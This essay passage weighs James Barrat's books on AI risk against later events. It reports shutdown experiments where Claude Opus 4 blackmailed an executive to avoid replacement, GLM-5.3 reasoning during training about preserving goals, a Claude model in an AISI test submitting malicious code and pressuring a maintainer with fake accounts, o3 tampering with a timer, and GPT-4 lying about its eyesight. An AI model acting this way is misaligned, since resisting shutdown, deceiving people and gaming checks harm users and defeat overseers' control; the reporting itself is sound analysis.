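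Critics replied that the scenario was set up like a story, and that a model trained on human writing would continue it in the obvious way. The researchers' data count against the simplest form of this criticism, that the model was knowingly acting a part. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. One would expect the reverse if it were knowingly acting. This doesn't rule out imitation, since a model can follow a familiar plot without describing it as fiction.

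In the most revealing version of the experiment, the replacement would have the *same* goal. *p* and *q* are then about equal, so Omohundro's reasoning gives a model no grounds to resist, but models still resorted to blackmail. That looks more like a habit picked up in training, perhaps from the many stories about people trying to keep their jobs or computers trying to survive. The training data probably includes stories about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in the film that first got Barrat interested in AI.

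A habit of this kind could still be dangerous, but developers can train a model out of it or leave the stories out of its training data. If resistance instead follows from having goals at all, training away one instance of resistance does not remove the cause.

Apollo Research, a safety lab, found something closer to Omohundro's prediction. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), it reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned during training about how its present actions would affect later models. Nobody had prompted it to do so, so the objection about leading prompts is much weaker here. Omohundro's second drive includes protecting one's goals from change, but GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting the goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning would preserve bad goals just as well.

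These results weaken Marcus's original position, since models now do some of what he said they didn't do. They also don't fit the relentless machine in Barrat's book. Today's models resist shutdown in some situations and allow it in others, and small changes in wording can determine which.

### Misuse before AGI

When Smithsonian magazine asked what was new in his thinking, Barrat said that on the way to human-level intelligence, people would misuse AI, including for crime, and that there would be AI-related mistakes. He was right about all of this, though parts were easy to predict.

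The surveillance Barrat described was already happening when the book came out. His example was the National Security Agency's collection of phone and internet data, which Edward Snowden had revealed a few months earlier. Concern has since shifted to LLMs, which can read and summarise what earlier systems could only collect. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk.

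Barrat's predictions about crime have held up more clearly. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, although it sometimes made up its findings. AI has also made it much easier to find security flaws. Clubic, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026), counted more than 100,000 by mid-November. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled. Defenders benefit too, because they can fix a flaw once someone has reported it.

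Some recent AI failures resemble the dangers Barrat described. In July 2026, during a UK AI Security Institute security test with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), says that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person. Less serious incidents are routine. Anthropic screens its agents' actions before they happen, and KSL reports that in August the company blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000, though not all of these would have done damage.

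Barrat's warning about autonomous weapons has also held up, except for his prediction about who could afford them. He told Smithsonian magazine that 56 nations were developing battlefield robots and that at first only rich countries would be able to afford autonomous ones, which they would use against soldiers from poor countries. But drones turned out to be cheap. United Nations investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya's civil war had used drones that could attack without a link to an operator, and both sides in Ukraine have used drones that can follow a target by themselves after losing their radio signal.

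Governments have moved much more slowly. In November 2013, a few weeks after Barrat's book came out, they agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons at the UN. They did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to a December 2026 DefenseScoop report on an internal memo.

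Some people who build AI object to this work. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) reported in July that Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had resigned over Google's military contracts. Barrat expected AI makers to stay quiet about such matters because many wanted DARPA's money. Several have spoken out, though the contracts have gone ahead.

### What nobody can test yet

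Barrat also said that advanced weapons would eventually turn on people in general. Nothing like that has happened. Autonomous weapons have killed people, but those who launched them intended it, and a drone accident would be much smaller than what he had in mind.

Nobody has built the microscopic factories in the Busy Child story, or any general-purpose machine of that size that can copy itself from whatever material is around. Nor has anyone shown that such a machine is impossible. Living cells copy themselves, but they need particular nutrients and conditions. Barrat's wider argument doesn't depend on the factories, since a superintelligence could presumably find other ways to do harm, but this makes the argument harder to test or refute.

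Barrat's predictions about extinction and the behaviour of a superintelligence are harder to assess. All the shutdown experiments involve systems that researchers can still monitor, switch off and rerun repeatedly. A far more capable system might have more coherent goals, so that Omohundro's reasoning would fit it better than it fits today's models. It might equally have learned from better training to accept correction. Good behaviour in a test would not distinguish these cases very well, because a system whose goals conflicted with its developers' goals would have a strong reason to behave well until it could no longer be switched off.

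## What did his 2025 book keep, and what did it change?

### The 2023 preface

A British publisher reissued *Our Final Invention* in July 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT came out, with a new preface by Barrat. He was pleased that many AI researchers were by then giving warnings like his. But he ended the preface by writing that he was frightened, because he thought greedy company bosses had released powerful language models to the public without any means of controlling them.

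*The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023) quotes some of Barrat's evidence. Barrat wrote that programming, poetry and translation were "unplanned" skills of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and that the models could translate languages missing from their training. He added that other models had lied to get past a Captcha (a test meant to keep bots out), contributed to a suicide, professed love to users and asked for freedom.

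Barrat made some of this sound more mysterious than it was. Nobody had set out to build a translator, but about 7% of the words in GPT-3's training text were not English. OpenAI had also been deliberately training models on program code since at least 2021.

The Captcha lie came from a safety test of GPT-4. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help with a Captcha, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers had suggested the site and helped the model use it, but they hadn't told it to lie. This is the best item on Barrat's list because it is a small, real case of a system deceiving a person to get a task done.

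The publisher was less careful in its copy for the new edition, which appears on Boost Insights. It credited Barrat with predicting much of an "intelligence explosion" that was "now ripping through our culture". People had taken up chatbots very quickly, but Good and Barrat both used the term to mean machines designing better machines.

### A book about products on sale

Barrat's next book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, came out in September 2025. He had already used that title for the chapter on I. J. Good in his 2013 book. The first book opened with an imaginary machine escaping from its makers. In the new book, according to its table of contents, the intelligence explosion doesn't get its own chapter until the sixth of thirteen. Much of the first five chapters is about generative AI, which produces text, pictures and sound, and the companies that sell it.

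Many of Barrat's complaints are now about harms that have already happened. In *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the book, he gives the example of a chatbot citing an invented 2019 Stanford study, with an invented author and an invented finding that 73% of daily chocolate eaters had better memories. The citation looks real enough to copy into an essay. He also objects to faked photographs, propaganda and biased answers, and to companies training models on copyrighted work.

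Barrat calls generative AI "unreliable, unpredictable, and illegal" in one chapter title. "Illegal" was about half right. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. In the month Barrat's book came out, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

Some of the material dated quickly. The publisher's copy for the audiobook, Playaway's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), states that only about 5% of US businesses use AI, supposedly because they know its failings. By December 2026 a quarter did, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*.

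### Skills that nobody planned

Barrat now argues that these "surprise skills", which models pick up as they get bigger, are a source of danger. If developers can't predict what the next model will be able to do, they can't rule out dangerous abilities.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford objected that many of these sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰. If *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as models grow, the share of completely correct answers goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Counting only complete answers therefore makes a steady improvement in digit accuracy look like a sudden jump.

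This weakens Barrat's argument but doesn't refute it. A sum with one wrong digit is useless, so the leap is real for anyone using the model. Researchers can also track gradual improvement only in skills they have thought of in advance, and they were unlikely to be measuring GPT-3's ability to lie about its eyesight.

### The slow route, and the missing date

In an extract on the website Big Think, Barrat (2025) describes a "slow route" to the intelligence explosion. On this route, companies automate more and more work, so people lose their jobs, then their money, and with it their influence over politicians. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher, told him that people would then soon lose the ability to defend their rights. The chapter title "two roads to ignition" fits this distinction between a slow route through the economy and the fast one Barrat took from Good.

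The slow route is easier to believe than the Busy Child story because it requires no escape and no microscopic factories. But Barrat's evidence for it is weak. He cites 260,000 technology jobs lost in 2023, when many companies were shedding staff they had hired during the pandemic. Goldman Sachs later counted only 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune. He also cites a poll by the staffing firm Adecco in which 41% of executives expected AI to shrink their workforces within five years. He says that on this evidence, a forecast of 300 million jobs lost or drastically changed could come true in that time. But the share of executives who expect cuts doesn't show how large the cuts will be.

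Some newer evidence is more favourable to him. Employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The share had been falling for decades before chatbots, so AI can't be the whole cause. People can also still vote, and in the US elections of November 2026 the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring AI safety did well, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

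Barrat gives no year for AGI in the extract or in his summary, although another chapter is called "countdown". The closest he comes is "I don't think we have many decades to preserve a role for ourselves", which is about work. In the summary he writes "If we ever reach AGI", which is more cautious than his 2013 statement that someone would create it "someday soon". The "if" is weak evidence that he has become more doubtful, because in the extract he describes generative AI as advancing towards AGI.

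Other people have been more willing to name a year. Wolfman Productions' *Can we Survive Superintelligence?*, an advertisement for Barrat's talks, cites unnamed experts who put AGI five years away. According to jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027.

### What he kept

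The 2025 book keeps Barrat's underlying argument from 2013. He still expects companies and governments to race for AGI because the winner could dominate whole industries, and he still calls AI a black box. In 2013 he predicted that human-level systems would be "unpredictable and inscrutable all of the time". Tarter quotes this line in *"The Intelligence Explosion" by James Barrat*, when introducing an interview with him about the new book. Barrat was still discussing Omohundro's basic drives on a podcast in March 2026 (Byford and Barrat, 2026, *Intelligence explosion with James Barrat*).

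Barrat also keeps Good's feedback loop, but he describes it more loosely. His new summary says Good started from a machine "as smart as a human", but Good started from one far smarter than any human. Most people could not design a better AI, so a machine of ordinary human ability might not be able to either. Barrat could answer that a company can run thousands of copies of the machine day and night, but that is a different argument from Good's and needs its own evidence.

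He also kept the example of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Barrat says that high-frequency trading programs triggered it. US regulators traced the start to one fund's program, which sold about $4.1 billion of futures contracts without regard to price, and found that high-frequency traders then made the fall worse. The fall ended when the exchange's software automatically paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. The crash shows that programs can interact faster than people can follow. It also shows that a simple automatic pause can work, though a pause would help less against a system with a reason to disable it.

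Barrat has become more pessimistic about human survival. In 2013 he concluded that extinction was likely unless people prepared very carefully. In the new book he says he doesn't "think we're going to make it", according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*. The change is smaller than it looks, since the first book already had lines such as "If by some fluke we avoid an intelligence explosion", one of several that Gareth John collected in a critical review. But readers could at least treat the first book as advice to prepare.

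Barrat doesn't mention in his summary that anything in the first book turned out wrong. The cognitive architectures and the small companies building them are gone. The Kirkus review of *The Intelligence Explosion* lists the companies now racing for AGI as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. An account of how the first book had held up would have helped readers decide how far to trust his new forecasts.

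### Has AI ever shown common sense?

Barrat warns that a superintelligence told to eliminate cancer might do it by eliminating people, and adds, "Common sense is not something AI has ever demonstrated." Because he says "ever," a single counterexample would disprove the claim, and it was already wrong when he wrote it.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense built on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The question is what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" switches the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader has to know how objects fit into containers. By 2019 programs answered about 90% of Levesque's questions correctly. Researchers then built a larger and harder set, on which GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023 and people scored 94%.

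In 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which makes it harder to argue that models pass such tests by picking up statistical hints in the wording. Nobody can spell out every detail of a job that long, so the agent has to work out what its user would want. Judgement is still a weak point. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own research and found that none met the standard it expects of staff on any task, partly because they struggled to pick out the key findings (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026).

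A deeper problem with the cancer example is that any current chatbot can explain that a person who asks for an end to cancer doesn't want the patients killed. It is uncertain whether a system that can explain this will act accordingly. METR found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3, when asked to make a program run faster, sometimes tampered with the timer instead. When asked afterwards whether the user had intended this, it answered no. The Claude model that attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute's test also often answered that such an attack would be harmful when the institute asked about it separately.

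The story of the machine that takes its orders too literally dates from when people expected programmers to write a goal into an AI. In Baum's 2013 version, a machine makes people happy by putting electrodes in their brains. LLM developers instead reward a model for results during training, and the model can learn to get the reward without doing what they intended. Barrat's worry is therefore still valid, but a lack of common sense doesn't explain it.

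### The remedies and what became of them

Baum complained that only about half a chapter of the 2013 book was about what anyone could do, and he suggested starting with a ban on high-frequency trading. Barrat did make some proposals, and enough time has passed to see what happened to them.

He wanted AI researchers to hold a meeting like the one at Asilomar, California, in 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, gathered AI researchers at the same conference centre, and they produced 23 principles. One was that systems designed to improve themselves recursively must be subject to strict safety and control measures. Another was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, signed the principles.

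Barrat got his meeting, but it changed little. The biologists' rules had force because the US government made them a condition of research grants in 1976, and AI companies don't depend on grants. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, and Gray was right that there was no chance they would. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training its most capable models for 11 days that autumn, but this was one company's response to its own incident, in which one of the models had gained limited internet access.

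Barrat also suggested an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. No such body exists for AI, and recent diplomatic efforts do not give inspectors the right to enter data centres. The United States and China set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, and in November President Trump said that he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details, as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on human oversight and independent checks in 2027.

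Inspection would also be harder than it is for nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium, and they could perhaps count AI chips, but anyone can copy a trained model. Barrat's new book includes a comparison between releasing open-source code and publishing the plans for a nuclear bomb. If that is even roughly right, an agency would have to act before a model is released, because it could not recall the copies.

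Omohundro made the most technical proposal. Engineers would first build a limited AI and prove mathematically that it was safe. They would then use it to help design a somewhat more powerful system, prove that one safe too, and repeat the process. Every step has to be sound, and if each has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, 100 steps have only a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰).

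AI has recently made part of this plan more realistic, because it can now write long proofs that a computer checks line by line. But a proof only shows that a system meets a written specification, and nobody has defined "safe for people" mathematically. Nobody has proved that a leading LLM meets such a specification either, and developers rely mainly on tests and monitoring.

In his 2025 summary Barrat asks for "strong oversight, regulations, and a commitment to transparency". Baum's complaint about the first book applies even more here, since Barrat doesn't say who should regulate what. Governments have nevertheless adopted some measures of this kind. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.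 Nationally, the arrangements in the United States are voluntary. Six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

### How readers received it

Reviewers mostly agreed that *The Intelligence Explosion* was alarming but disagreed about whether that was enough. Publishers Weekly found that it "frightens more than it convinces" and has few alternative views. Peter made much the same complaint about the first book in 2014. Kirkus Reviews was kinder. It called the book "gripping, unsettling", praised its plentiful notes, and pointed out that Barrat does acknowledge AI's benefits in medicine, robotics and research. Kevin Canfield wrote about it in the *San Francisco Chronicle* alongside another new book that foretold doom. On Goodreads, it averaged 3.5 out of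 5 across 148 ratings, and one reader who liked its treatment of copyright found the rest "insanely repetitive".

The endorsements on the same page are warmer. The futurologist Adam Ford called the book a wake-up call. Omohundro also praised it but was more hopeful than Barrat, writing that he believed there were solutions to the problems it describes.

Gary Marcus's endorsement is the most interesting because in 2013 he doubted that machines would develop drives of their own. He writes that AGI is "years or even decades (and not just months) away" and that Barrat is right that we are not prepared. Marcus has spent years criticising generative AI as unreliable and the companies selling it as irresponsible. Barrat now makes those complaints too, so Marcus could recommend his book without expecting an intelligence explosion soon.
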